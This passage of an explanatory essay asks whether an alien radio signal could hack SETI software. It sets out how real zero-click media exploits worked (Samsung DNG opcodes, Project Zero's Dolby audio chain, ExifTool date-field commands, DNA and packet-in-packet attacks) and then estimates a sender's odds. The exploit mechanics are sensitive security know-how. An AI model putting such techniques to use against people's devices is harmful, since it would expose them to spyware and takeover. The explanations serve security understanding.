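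The other two lists contained 20,240 opcodes with an ID number that is not in the specification. The decoder skips unknown opcodes, but only after reserving a small piece of memory for each one, which it later releases. The attackers used these opcodes to control which pieces of memory were free when the decoder needed somewhere to put the picture.

The faulty operation adds a chosen number to the values in one or more colour planes. A colour picture has three planes, for red, green and blue, but the attackers' file specified a plane numbered above 5,000. The decoder never checked whether that plane existed. It also miscalculated where to stop, so it changed a single value about 10,000 bytes away from the picture's data. The attackers could repeat this with any distance and any number.

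The attackers first targeted the record that contains the picture's dimensions. Android's allocator hands out memory in a partly random order, so they couldn't know exactly where the record was. They therefore made the same change to 240 neighbouring pieces of memory, one of which was bound to be the record. Most of the others contained opcodes that the attackers had put there as filler, so damaging them did not matter. The changed record gave the one-pixel picture's size as about 1.7 billion pixels each way, so the decoder let other opcodes work far outside the picture.

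Address randomization was the next obstacle, as in FORCEDENTRY, and the attackers overcame it with another standard opcode. This one replaces every value in a picture with the corresponding value from a table of 65,536 entries. Since an address in memory is also a row of values, a table can convert one address into another without the attackers knowing either.

In an example with invented numbers, suppose a phone loads a library at an unpredictable multiple of 1,000, from 0 to 9,000. The library marks every cropping opcode with an address that ends in 240 and every table opcode with one that ends in 300. The attackers write a table that turns 0240 into 0300, 1240 into 1300, and so on up to 9240 into 9300. Whichever multiple the phone used, one of those ten entries will turn a cropping opcode into a table opcode. The real phones had 16 possibilities, and the attackers' table covered all 16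 for each of seven versions of the library.

The attackers converted a cropping opcode in this way and made it use part of the library's own memory as its table. When the decoder ran the converted opcode, it copied real addresses from the library into an area the attackers could modify. Further tables changed these into the addresses of useful snippets of existing code. The decoder then ran the snippets in a chain, much as in return-oriented programming, and the last one passed a command to the phone's *shell*, the program that carries out typed commands.

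That command searched the phone's WhatsApp pictures for the file it had come from. The file was both a valid DNG and a valid ZIP archive, and the command unpacked and ran spyware from it that could access all the photos and videos on the phone. As with FORCEDENTRY, one file was enough to overcome the unknown layout of memory.

Two of the six pictures arrived on the same day, perhaps on the same phone. One was for an older Android allocator and the other for its replacement. If so, the sender may not have known which allocator the phone used and tried both, just as the tables covered seven versions of the library. A sender can prepare for all the likely versions only by having them to study.

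Samsung fixed the fault in April 2025. Project Zero considered it shallow enough for routine testing to have found it. In August, Apple fixed a DNG flaw of its own, which Quarkslab, a French security company, traced to two fields that both give the number of values per pixel. If one was 2 and the other 1, the decoder wrote past the end of its buffer. Attackers had reportedly used the flaw in zero-click attacks, possibly along with a WhatsApp fault that could make a phone fetch and process a file from any web address.

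### The Pixel 9: audio that the phone transcribes by itself

In January 2026, Google's Project Zero team published a zero-click exploit it had developed for the company's Pixel 9 phone. The team wanted to test whether anyone but the best-funded attackers could still exploit faults in media decoders on a modern Android phone, which manufacturers and other researchers had doubted.

The exploit arrives as audio attached to a text message. Google Messages transcribes incoming audio before the recipient opens the message, and it will use any audio decoder on the phone. Dolby makes one of these decoders, for formats found mostly in films and television programmes. Android phones have no software for recording in these formats, so a real voice message would hardly ever need the decoder.

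Dolby's format allows blocks of extra data with no stated limit on their length. Before the decoder reserves memory for a block, it rounds the length up to a multiple of eight. If the length is within a few bytes of the largest number that fits into 64 bits, rounding causes another integer overflow, and the result wraps around to almost zero. The decoder then reserves almost no memory and starts copying an enormous block. Copying stops when the surrounding container runs out of data, so the attacker controls how many bytes are written past the end of the buffer and what they contain.

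The exploit consists of three audio files attached to one message, and the phone decodes them in turn. The first two alter the memory allocator's record of a large buffer so that the buffer moves slightly each time. This leaves an old record where the third file can use it to take control of the decoder.

According to Project Zero, address randomization was by far the hardest defence to overcome. The exploit avoids most of the randomization by overwriting only the end of an address and leaving the unknown beginning unchanged. That leaves two hexadecimal digits to guess, one in the address of a buffer and one in the address of the decoder's library. Each digit has 16 possible values, so an attempt succeeds about once in 16 × 16 = 256 times.

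A wrong guess crashes the decoder, but Android restarts it after about three seconds, and the attacker can send the message again. Project Zero put the average time to success at around six minutes, though 256 attempts at three seconds each would take nearly 13 minutes. The phone doesn't have to send anything back. If the addresses change at every restart, an attacker who sent the message a thousand times over 50 minutes would have about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding.

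After the researchers took control of the decoder, Android's restrictions blocked the usual ways of running new code. The researchers found a special file, intended for debugging, that lets a program rewrite its own memory, including its instructions. To use it, they needed the address of a system function that writes to files, but the decoder never calls that function. They took the address of a different function, adjusted its last digits, and repeatedly ran a snippet of the decoder's code that adds 343 to a number in memory until they reached the address they wanted. A second flaw, in a driver (software that operates a piece of hardware), then gave them control of the whole phone.

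Google Project Zero described the work involved in a companion post. One researcher found the Dolby fault in less than two days, after the team had spent about three weeks studying the decoder and setting up tools. Exploiting the fault took eight person-weeks. Finding the driver flaw took under a day, using a tool that had taken about four weeks to develop, and writing a basic exploit took another three weeks. The figures are for a very experienced team, and they leave out some failures, since the team had already examined other audio decoders with mixed results. Even so, Project Zero was surprised at how little effort it took.

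The repairs took much longer. Project Zero reported the fault to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Samsung was the first phone maker to deliver a fix, 139 days later. Pixel owners got theirs on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the fault became public. Android had rated the fault moderate, while Samsung rated it critical. Dolby said in its advisory that the most common result was a crash or restart of the media player. Project Zero replied that this is true of even the most severe memory corruption.

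The team also warned that new AI features could greatly increase the amount of software that strangers can reach without the user clicking anything. A phone that summarizes, transcribes or indexes messages must first decode their contents. The Samsung service and the Google transcription feature both exposed decoders to attackers this way.

In May 2026, Google Project Zero described adapting the exploit for the Pixel 10. The new phone had the same Dolby fault, but the exploit relied on the positions of many items in one version of the library, and most of the work was replacing these with the positions in the new version. The Pixel 9 exploit had also overwritten a function that was not available on the Pixel 10, and the researchers found a substitute by trial and error. They have not managed to exploit the fault on Apple devices, because Apple had compiled the decoder with an extra bounds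 check.

The Pixel 10 did not have the driver from the Pixel 9. The team spent two hours examining another driver by the same developers and found a flaw so simple that five lines of code gave them access to the core of the operating system. They wrote the full exploit in less than a day. The adapted Dolby exploit works only on phones that have not received the January 2026 update.

### Commands in a photo's date

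Some malicious pictures work without corrupting memory. ExifTool is a free program that reads and edits metadata, such as a photo's date or camera model. Photographers, archivists and investigative journalists use it, often without realizing it, because many other programs have it built in. Kaspersky's *The ExifTool vulnerability* describes CVE-2026-3102, a flaw that the security company's researchers discovered. An attacker could write shell commands into a photo's date and time field, and a vulnerable copy of ExifTool on a Mac would run them. The picture itself could look normal.

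The attacker only has to know how ExifTool handles dates and how to write commands for a Mac, and needs no memory addresses or knowledge of the processor. The flaw exists only on macOS, and the attack works only if ExifTool is running with an option that outputs raw values, such as "6" for a photo's orientation instead of a description. Kaspersky considers a targeted attack on a newsroom or a forensic laboratory unusual but realistic. ExifTool 13.50 fixed the flaw.

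Spyware makers have also exploited a flaw in photo or video processing that may not have involved memory corruption. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports that in January and early February 2025, someone used Paragon's Graphite spyware to compromise a European journalist's iPhone in a zero-click attack over iMessage. The same iMessage account also targeted the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino. According to Help Net Security's *iOS zero-click attacks used to deliver Graphite spyware (CVE-2025-43200)*, the attack exploited a logic issue in how the phone processed a photo or video shared through an iCloud link. A logic issue is a mistake in a program's rules, which an attacker can exploit without corrupting memory.

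### How common such attacks are

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a Google report, counts 90 of them in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Fifteen of the 2025 flaws were in phone operating systems, up from nine the year before. Memory corruption accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the 2025 total.

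Google does not publish the share of zero-days that come from flaws in decoding media or other files. Charrier and colleagues name two from 2025 that involve DNG pictures, including the Apple flaw from August, and the flaw behind the Graphite attacks also meets their definition. That is at least three of the 90 zero-days, or about 3 per cent. The true share may be higher because the published categories do not separate file decoding from other operating system faults.

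The count is also conservative. Google has not confirmed that attackers exploited the fault in the six WhatsApp pictures as a zero-day, although all six were in circulation before Samsung fixed the fault. The count also omits attacks that nobody detects, and a successful zero-click attack gives its victim nothing to notice. For the first time, Google attributed more of the year's zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to government espionage groups.

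Attackers can keep using a flaw after the vendor fixes it. Beer found crash logs from phones that were attacked through the BLASTPASS flaw in November 2023, two months after Apple's update. More recently, Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that attackers infected the activist's iPhone with Pegasus through an iMessage zero-click exploit in December 2025 or January 2026. Citizen Lab believes that Apple had already fixed the flaw in iOS 18.4.1. Apple released that update in April 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). If so, the infection would not count as a zero-day attack. Citizen Lab has not said what kind of file, if any, the message contained.

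Apple has sent another round of spyware warnings to an undisclosed number of users in 110 countries. It is not known how many of them received a malicious image or audio file.

Spyware can also arrive without a message. In October, *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) described investigations by Citizen Lab and the security company Confiant. They found that an Israeli firm, Discover-Tech, had used online advertisements to infect devices belonging to at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. The firm was allegedly working for the spyware maker Candiru. Online advertisements can contain program code as well as pictures, so these infections may not have involved a faulty image decoder.

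## What a radio telescope's software does to a signal before anyone reads it

The attackers who exploited phones through image and audio files wrote every byte of those files, including the length fields. A sender near another star can only transmit a wave, which the observatory's equipment measures and turns into a file. Whether such a signal could exploit the software depends on how precisely the sender can control the bytes in that file, and on whether any of those bytes specify a length, a type or an address.

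Breakthrough Listen, the most comprehensive search for alien signals so far, began in 2015 with $100 million committed over ten years. Its telescopes include the 100-metre dish at Green Bank in West Virginia, the Parkes dish in Australia and the MeerKAT array in South Africa.

### From the antenna to the disk

The antenna turns the incoming wave into a fluctuating voltage. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (MacMahon, Price and colleagues, 2017) describes the next steps at Green Bank. A digitizer measures the voltage three billion times a second and writes each measurement, or *sample*, as an 8-bit number. Circuit boards split the band into 512 channels, each about 3 megahertz wide, and send the results to ordinary servers in packets. The servers read the header that the boards put on each packet, sort the packets by time and save the contents.

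A sender usually has very little influence on the samples. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) calculates that its search of the nearest star could detect a transmitter with an effective power of 1.9 gigawatts. The paper's figures imply that in a channel 3 megahertz wide, the voltage from such a signal would be about 1/3,000 of the noise voltage. The search can find the signal only by adding up half an hour of data. To match the noise, the transmitter would need an effective power of about 17 petawatts, roughly 850 times that of Arecibo's planetary radar.

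Even a sender with that much power would have trouble choosing the bytes that get stored. Splitting the band into channels makes each stored number a weighted sum of many samples, so the sender would have to know the weights and when each sample is taken. MacMahon and colleagues note that the timing of their boards is uncertain by 8 samples either way until someone calibrates it on a source in the sky.

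Even if the sender managed this, the samples would resemble the pixels of a picture, which are numbers that a program stores, adds and multiplies. Attackers can use a large area of memory filled with numbers they chose, as the makers of BLASTPASS did when they placed a fake object in one. But they first need a fault that makes the program treat those numbers as something else.

### Who writes the length fields

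*The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Lebofsky, Croft and colleagues, 2019), a later paper in the same series, describes the raw files, which alternate between headers and blocks of samples. One header line, BLOCSIZE, gives the length of the next block, which at Green Bank is usually 134,217,728 bytes (64 channels × 524,288 samples × 4 bytes). Other lines give the number of channels and the number of bits per value. If one of these lines were wrong, a carelessly written program could overflow a buffer, as the caption parser did. But the recorder fills them in from its own settings and the telescope's control system, so a signal from the sky does not change them.

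Some header text affects later processing. The software normally deletes raw data after summarizing it, but keeps it if the target's name, which the observers choose, contains the letters DIAG.

Breakthrough Listen has also had a mismatch between the programs that write and read its files. Its recorder padded headers with zeros to write faster, but many existing tools expected the samples to start right after the last header line. The project at first rewrote the files and later updated the tools. The makers of FORCEDENTRY exploited a similar mismatch, but in a file they had written themselves.

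| Stage | What the sender can influence | Who determines lengths and types |
|---|---|---|
| Digitizing | each voltage, mixed with noise | the hardware's designers |
| Raw file | sample values | the observatory |
| Averaged file | power at each frequency | the observatory |
| Search for tones | frequency, drift and strength of each detection | the programmers, except for the number of detections |
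| Conversion into bits | every bit, if the signal is strong | whoever writes the decoder, possibly following the sender |

### Does averaging destroy the message?

In *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, responds to the concern Carrigan raised in 2003. He says all radio SETI experiments average the incoming signal for seconds or even minutes, which smooths away any message with a lot of information in it, and he compares the averaging to "a microbe filter".

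To make the files that Breakthrough Listen searches for narrow tones, software takes about a million samples from one channel and calculates how much power they contain at each of a million finer frequencies, 2.8 hertz apart. It keeps the power and discards the phase, which is the position of the wave within its cycle. It then adds up 51 of these spectra, so each number in the file covers about 18 seconds. In that time, the link that Carrigan imagined would have transmitted 1.8 million bits. Radio transmissions usually encode bits as rapid changes in phase, frequency or strength, and nobody could recover the bits from these totals.

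The results go into a *filterbank* file, a header followed by a grid of numbers. Before publication, the project converts most of these files to HDF5, a widely used scientific format. Its optical telescope produces images in FITS, the standard astronomy format.

A sender could still create a pattern that survives averaging by slowly switching thousands of tones on and off, one in each fine channel. A band 1 megahertz wide has room for about 358,000 such tones, which could carry nearly 20,000 bits per second if the sender had enough power. Breakthrough Listen also makes a second file, for studying pulsars, by averaging over only a third of a millisecond. If a bright signal flashed a thousand times a second, the individual flashes would show up in that file.

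Shostak's argument also fails for raw recordings, which include the data sent to SETI@home's volunteers. According to iTnews' *ET could hack internet*, theirs were the computers Carrigan thought might be at risk. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI@home* that each volunteer's computer received 107 seconds of unaveraged samples. In the early years, each sample had only two bits, one for the sign of each of two voltages. A signal somewhat stronger than the noise could have determined most of those bits, so these samples were much easier to control than the 8-bit ones at Green Bank.

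Other steps protected the volunteers. The project divided its band into 256 narrow strips and sent them out separately, so a transmission at Carrigan's 100 kilobits per second would have spanned about ten strips or more. It filtered each strip and usually encoded the result as text, using a small set of characters. It wrote the header itself, including the number of samples and the telescope details. The volunteer's program used the samples only for arithmetic.

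Storage has become cheaper since 2003, and searches now keep more of the original signal. MacMahon and Czech (2026) report in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* that the project's automatic survey at MeerKAT saves a "stamp" for its detections, a small piece of the raw voltages that astronomers can reprocess later. A similar system at the Very Large Array in New Mexico receives the digitizers' raw output from every antenna, according to *COSMIC* (2023). Shostak made an exception for optical searches, which could easily record a long series of ones and zeros sent by laser.

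Averaging is therefore a less dependable protection than Shostak suggested, because it depends on what astronomers choose to store. The volunteers were safer because no program takes a length or an instruction from the samples, and that protection still applies to raw recordings.

### The one length that the sky determines

The next program searches the averaged files for narrow tones. A transmitter on a rotating planet accelerates relative to Earth, so its frequency drifts. The software tries many drift rates, adds up the power along each one and records a *hit* when the total stands out from the noise. Smith and colleagues got 4,172,702 hits from a campaign that spent 26 hours on Proxima Centauri. Only 5,160 of them appeared when the telescope pointed at the star and disappeared when it pointed elsewhere. After inspecting these, they had one left, which they called BLC1.

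Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* that BLC1 was interference from human electronics. They found dozens of signals that drifted the same way. Some were separated from BLC1 in frequency by multiples of about 2 megahertz, a common rate for clocks in digital circuits.

A hit consists of a few fixed-size numbers, such as frequency, drift rate and strength. But the signal determines how many hits there are, and the software has to store them all or stop. The hit count is the closest thing to a length field that a signal from the sky can control.

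SETI@home stops analysing a piece of data if it finds more than 8 simple spikes or 30 detections in all. Korpela and colleagues ran the program without these limits on a recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, and it reported 1,058,290 detections. If the program had reserved memory for only 30 detections and kept writing, it would have overflowed its buffer.

The project introduced the limit to keep interference from filling its database. Interference typically triggers the limit in 3 per cent of the pieces, and in up to 30 per cent at bad times. So transmitters on Earth constantly test this part of the software, and a fault that crashed it would be hard to overlook. These accidental tests make a simple overflow less likely, but they don't cover the inputs a skilled attacker would choose.

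Even with an overflow, the sender would have difficulty controlling what the program writes, because the program calculates those numbers itself. For one type of detection, it returns 64 brightness values of one byte each. Those bytes could hold a short piece of code, but a valid detection requires values that rise and fall in a bell curve, as they do when a source passes through the telescope's beam. Useful machine instructions are unlikely to follow that curve.

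### When someone tries to read the message

Michael Garrett of Jodrell Bank distinguishes a monotone signal from a modulated one, in which the sender varies the wave to carry information. Cooper and Ejaz give the example of the Wow! signal, a strong radio signal that the Big Ear telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977. It contained no detectable information. If it came from a distant transmitter, the telescope may have detected only its raw energy and missed any message. They argue that a detection can't hurt anyone if nobody can work out the content.

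Whether a message can be recovered depends on the recording as well as the signal. BLC1 was less than 4 hertz wide, so with simple modulation it could have carried only a few bits per second. At that rate, the 376-byte Slammer worm would take about 13 minutes to arrive. But the files in which Smith and colleagues found BLC1 averaged the power over about 17 seconds, so a message sent at that speed would have been lost.

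A convincing detection would lead astronomers to point other telescopes at the source and keep the raw voltages. Garrett's draft revision of SETI's principles calls for recording all data bearing on the evidence, as far as practicable. In 2023, Breakthrough Listen took part in a rehearsal called A Sign in Space, in which a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message. MacMahon and Czech list Green Bank, the Very Large Array and the Allen Telescope Array in California among the telescopes that received it.

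Someone would then have to *demodulate* the signal by writing software that turns the changes in the wave into bits. If the signal is strong, or uses a code that lets the receiver correct errors, the sender can determine every bit. An interstellar sender would then have the kind of control that the makers of FORCEDENTRY had over their PDF. The risk begins when a program goes on to parse the bits, reading some of them as a length or as a choice between operations.

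Terrestrial radio software has had faults at this point. *Exploiting Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities in Software Defined Radios* demonstrates two buffer overflows in a receiver made with GNU Radio, a free toolkit for building receivers in software. Both are in the part that handles the *link layer*, where software interprets demodulated bits as separate packets. The examples came from poorly designed components, so they do not show that the whole toolkit is unsafe.

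A radio transmission may be unable to trigger a flaw even if the flaw is described as affecting "raw RF input". Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-34450* (2025) describes an overflow in rtl_433, a program that decodes signals from devices such as wireless thermometers. Oversized or specially crafted radio data can make the program write past the end of a buffer. However, the severity rating assumes that the attacker already has access to the computer, which someone transmitting from outside would not have.

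### The flaw in SETI@home

In December 2002, the Dutch student Berend-Jan Wever discovered a buffer overflow in the SETI@home program that volunteers ran on their computers. Wever (2003) explains in *Seti@home information leakage and remote compromise* that the program fetched its data over the web, and that an overlong line in the server's reply could overflow a buffer and let an attacker redirect the processor. He confirmed the flaw in seven versions, for Linux, Windows and FreeBSD, and wrote a working exploit for several of the Linux versions.

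The attack had to come from the internet. The attacker needed to redirect the volunteer's connection to their own machine, which impersonated the Berkeley server. An alien transmission could not carry out this attack, because the server composed the replies and the telescope's samples did not affect the length of that line.

The program also sent the computer's processor type and operating system over the network without encryption, so anyone who could monitor the connection could learn which exploit to use. Wever found signs of a similar overflow in the main server at Berkeley but did not try to exploit it. An attacker who took over that server could have attacked every volunteer, and about half a million were active at the time.

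SETI@home confirmed the problem in January 2003. CERT/CC's *SETI@home client vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2003), a public warning issued on 7 April, the day after Wever's report, says a corrected version was available. The flaw later received the catalogue number CVE-2003-1118. Years after the repair, Andrew Siemion told io9 that competent security professionals had thoroughly vetted SETI@home. The earlier flaw still shows that a program can handle radio samples safely and have an exploitable fault in its network code.

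The libraries that read astronomical files have had faults too. In 2016, Cisco's Talos security team reported that the HDF5 library read an array's number of dimensions from a file without checking that it had reserved enough space for them. In 2018, Talos reported buffer overflows in CFITSIO, NASA's library for FITS files. An attacker has to write the file's structure to exploit these faults. A person on Earth could do that and send the file to an astronomer, but an interstellar sender influences only the measurements that the observatory stores in the file.

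### Exploits in DNA and in radio packets

A physical object or signal can carry an exploit through a measuring instrument. Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017), at the University of Washington, showed this with DNA in *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*. A DNA molecule is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, labelled A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine determines the order of the units and writes it to a text file, which other programs compress and analyse.

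The researchers encoded an exploit in a DNA strand of 176 letters, or 44 bytes at two bits per letter. They had to revise the exploit because very repetitive DNA is hard to manufacture. They ordered the strand from a commercial supplier and put it through a sequencing machine. When a compression program processed the resulting file, its data overflowed a buffer and gave the researchers control of the computer.

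The attack worked about 37 per cent of the time. Some attempts failed because a sequencing machine may read a strand from either end, and the exploit did not work when read backwards. Reading errors caused other attempts to fail.

The researchers had also made the target easy. They added the vulnerability themselves by giving an existing compression program, fqzcomp, a fixed-size buffer. They also turned off address randomization and let the computer run code from the stack. They knew of no real attack of this kind, but they found existing buffer overflows in some other programs that biologists use.

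The experiment shows that data from a scientific instrument can be harmful even though it started out as a measurement. But a sequencing machine gives an attacker two advantages that a telescope does not. First, it reproduces most letters exactly, while a telescope adds noise to every sample. Second, an attacker can use a longer molecule to produce a longer line in the file. By contrast, Breakthrough Listen usually records a star for five minutes at a time, however long the transmission lasts.

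In *Packets in Packets* (2011), Goodspeed, Bratus and colleagues carried out a radio attack that did not require a software bug. The attack targeted the simple digital radios found in many household and industrial sensors. Each packet starts with a run of zeros and a marker byte, followed by a length and the contents. A receiver ignores everything until it detects the marker, then treats what follows as a packet.

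The attacker hides a complete second packet, including its own zeros and marker, in the contents of an ordinary one. Normally the receiver handles the hidden packet as data. But if interference damages the outer marker, the receiver misses the start of the outer packet, finds the inner marker, and accepts the hidden packet as genuine. The researchers compared this to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which alarmed some listeners who had missed the introduction.

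The attacker doesn't need a radio. They can put the chosen bytes into something that a legitimate device will transmit without encryption, such as a file, and repeat them until interference damages the right marker. This attack depends on noise, although noise makes it harder to control a telescope's samples.

Breakthrough Listen's raw files also alternate between headers and blocks of samples. A program that uses BLOCSIZE to jump from one header to the next never searches the samples for headers. A repair tool for damaged files might, and could in principle mistake samples for a header. To exploit that, the sender would have to know the header's wording and send a signal that still produced those exact bytes after the channel filter and noise had altered it.

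## Whether a sender who has never seen our computers could write an exploit

A sender would have to know how Breakthrough Listen words its file headers to disguise a signal as one. An exploit depends on many more facts of that kind, and a civilization around another star may know none of them. Marcus Leech estimated that a sender who had to guess them would succeed about once in 10²⁰⁰⁸ attempts.

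### Leech's calculation

Leech gives the sender every advantage he can think of. The sender knows that our computers use binary, has inferred from our television and radio that we use eight-bit bytes, and guesses that memory addresses are 32 bits long. The astronomers record every bit of the transmission, which arrives at about 10 kilobytes per second. They run their software with full administrator rights, so a successful exploit can do anything on the machine.

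To attempt a stack overflow like the one in the caption example, the sender would first have to guess how far the return address is from the buffer. That distance depends on the size of the buffer, the subroutine's other variables, the number of processor registers the subroutine saves, and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). Leech supposes, for the sake of argument, that software for receiving SETI signals could have 100 million different layouts.

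The sender must also guess what address to write there. Leech assumes 64 plausible starting points for the stack and about 10 million possible addresses around each, partly because of address randomization. That makes 640 million possibilities, which he rounds up to a billion. There are only 4.3 billion 32-bit addresses, so this is hardly better than picking one at random.

Together, the two guesses have 10¹⁷ possible combinations. If each attempt is 256 bytes long, the shortest length Leech considers, sending them all would take 80 million years. At 4,096 bytes, the longest he considers, it would take 1.3 billion years.

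All this only makes the processor jump to the right place, and a working program still has to be there. Leech wrote a short one for Linux that fills a disk with random data, and he estimated that careful programming could reduce it to about 400 bytes. A worm also has to spread, so he allowed another 400 bytes for spreading. He then assumed that the sender fills the 800 bytes at random and that a billion of the possible strings would work. By his count there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings, so one in 10¹⁹⁹¹ is a working worm. Multiplying by the 10¹⁷ combinations makes the overall odds one in 10²⁰⁰⁸.

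Leech made an arithmetic error. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁸⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹²⁷, strings of 800 bytes. For 400 bytes, the correct number is about 10⁹⁶³, not the 10⁹⁸⁰ he gives. With the right figures, the chance of success is one in 10¹⁹³⁵ per attempt. Those odds are still hopeless, since a sender who had made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10²⁷.

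His guess that only a billion strings would work is also much too low. Many instructions have an equivalent that does the same job. If a worm contains 100 such instructions, that worm alone has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. But this correction doesn't make the sender's task feasible either.

### Why random bytes are the wrong test

Nearly all of Leech's enormous number comes from assuming that the sender picks the program's bytes at random. Someone who knows Linux and the processor it runs on would write the program instead, and it would probably work after a few corrections. A sender who knows neither can't do that, because they lack the processor's instruction codes, the way programs request services from the operating system, and a few names. Anyone who had those could write the rest, so the sender isn't missing 6,400 separate bits of information, one for every bit of the program.

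The sender can also guess the layout more efficiently than Leech assumes. An attacker can fill the whole overflow with copies of one guessed address, so that a copy lands on the return address in many different layouts. The Samsung exploit similarly made the same change to 240 neighbouring pieces of memory. If one 4,096-byte attempt covered all of Leech's layouts this way, the sender would only have to try the billion addresses, which would take 13 years instead of 80 million. This method can fail, because the copies may destroy something the program needs before the subroutine finishes.

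In another respect, Leech is too generous to the sender, because he counts only transmission time. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, which must be running again before the next guess can work. At 256 bytes per attempt, the software would have to crash and recover about 40 times a second for millions of years without any astronomer replacing it. In reality, somebody would investigate after the first few crashes, and if the astronomers gave up after ten, the sender would get only ten attempts, regardless of the link's speed.

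### Measuring ignorance in bits

Counting the bits of information the sender lacks is a more useful way to state the problem. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A sender who can make N different attempts can therefore cover log₂ N bits. A thousand attempts cover about 10 bits, and a million cover about 20. When facts are independent, their possibilities multiply, so their bits add. Leech's layouts amount to 27 bits and his addresses to 30.

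Suppose each attempt takes 1,000 bytes and the software always restarts at once. At 10 kilobytes per second, the sender can make ten attempts per second, or 32 billion in a century, enough to try every combination of about 35 bits. A link a thousand times faster would add only 10 bits, as would transmitting for 100,000 years instead of 100. If the astronomers allow just ten restarts, the sender can cover only about 3 bits.

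The next table compares two senders. One has a catalogue of all the computers and programs on Earth but doesn't know which ones the astronomers use. The other has no catalogue and has to guess the details one by one. The numbers of candidates are rough assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the problem.

| Fact about the target | Sender with a catalogue | Sender without a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
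| Word size | 2 bits (4 sizes) | 2 bits (4 sizes) |
| Instruction codes | 4 bits (16 types of processor) | 40 bits (5 codes, each one of 256) |
| System calls | 3 bits (8 operating systems) | 25 bits (3 numbers, each one of 300) |
| Version of the program and its libraries | 10 bits (1,000 versions) | 27 bits (Leech's layouts) |
| Memory address | 8 bits (as on the Pixel 9) | 30 bits (Leech's addresses) |
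| Total | 27 bits | 124 bits |

A *system call* is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. The operating system's programmers assigned a number to each kind of request.

The sender with a catalogue could try all 134 million combinations in about five months. That total includes 8 bits for the address, based on a fault like the one in the Pixel 9, which left two guesses, each with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. FORCEDENTRY reduced the guessing further by calculating its addresses on the phone. If the address instead took Leech's 30 bits, the total would be 49 bits, and the search would take about 1.8 million years.

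The sender without a catalogue would need more than 10²⁶ centuries. The instruction codes alone take 40 bits, which exceeds the budget for one century. That estimate is low, because the sender would also have to know how each instruction specifies the data it works on. Names are just as hard to guess. Leech's disk-wiping program has to open a file whose name includes a seven-letter abbreviation of English words. There are 8 billion ways to choose seven letters from an alphabet of 26, or 33 bits, and the sender would also need to know which number stands for which letter.

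So even a very patient sender could use guesswork only to choose between designs they already know.

### What a superior mind could work out

Leech assumes that the sender is at least as clever as we are but probably not vastly cleverer, because a vastly cleverer civilization would find something better to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, considers what a much greater intelligence could do with very little information in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that also makes an argument.

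In the story, humans are the superior minds, with an average IQ of 140 and one potential Einstein in every thousand people. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Researchers find that the bits form a grid, and some suspect it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second grid arrives and shows the objects slightly moved. From a handful of these pictures, the researchers work out much of the physics of another universe.

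Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame. If he is right, a sender who sees very little of Earth might still learn a great deal about it.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes the example. The laws of physics are short enough to write down, but many different laws would make an apple fall in the same way, and webcam footage isn't enough to tell them apart. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but the force is billions of times weaker than a light breeze. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The post's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by software that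 contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an intelligence that deduced either theory from them would be wrong about the world they show.

Yudkowsky agrees that, on average, one more bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The second point matters more for computers than for physics. Every apple obeys the law of gravity, so a film of one contains at least some evidence about that law, but practically none about the number that Linux programmers gave to the system call for opening a file.

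Leech accepts that an intelligent sender might deduce some facts about computers because there are reasons for them. Binary circuits are simple and reliable, buffer sizes in binary machines tend to be powers of two, and programmers anywhere may forget to check a length. But he regards the eight-bit byte as nearly an accident of culture. The capital and small letters of the English alphabet fit into roughly six bits, punctuation and control characters need more, and engineers could easily have settled on 7, 9, 10 or 11 bits.

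Instruction codes are probably partly reasoned and partly arbitrary. Engineers like codes that keep the circuits simple, so a brilliant sender could guess them better than chance. But often many arrangements are equally good. There are about 21 trillion ways to number 16 instructions, which is 44 bits of uncertainty if none is better than the rest.

Leech's paper illustrates how hard computer designs are to predict, even for someone who knows the history of computing well and has full access to Earth's machines. In the paper, which the SETI League publicized in December 2005, he described addresses of roughly 32 bits as a constant since the 1960s and "a very good bet". Ordinary computers and phones have since moved to 64 bits.

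Yudkowsky's characters also talk with the aliens before attacking their computers, rather than relying only on the flickering stars. They wait until the aliens explain how to reply, a million years after the first lessons in alien vocabulary. Then they study the aliens' psychology in conversation, persuade them to provide internet access and learn the network's protocols. After that, breaking in is trivial. The story therefore supports the view that a superior mind needs little time to write an exploit, but its characters have a two-way connection first.

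### What Earth's radio signals give away

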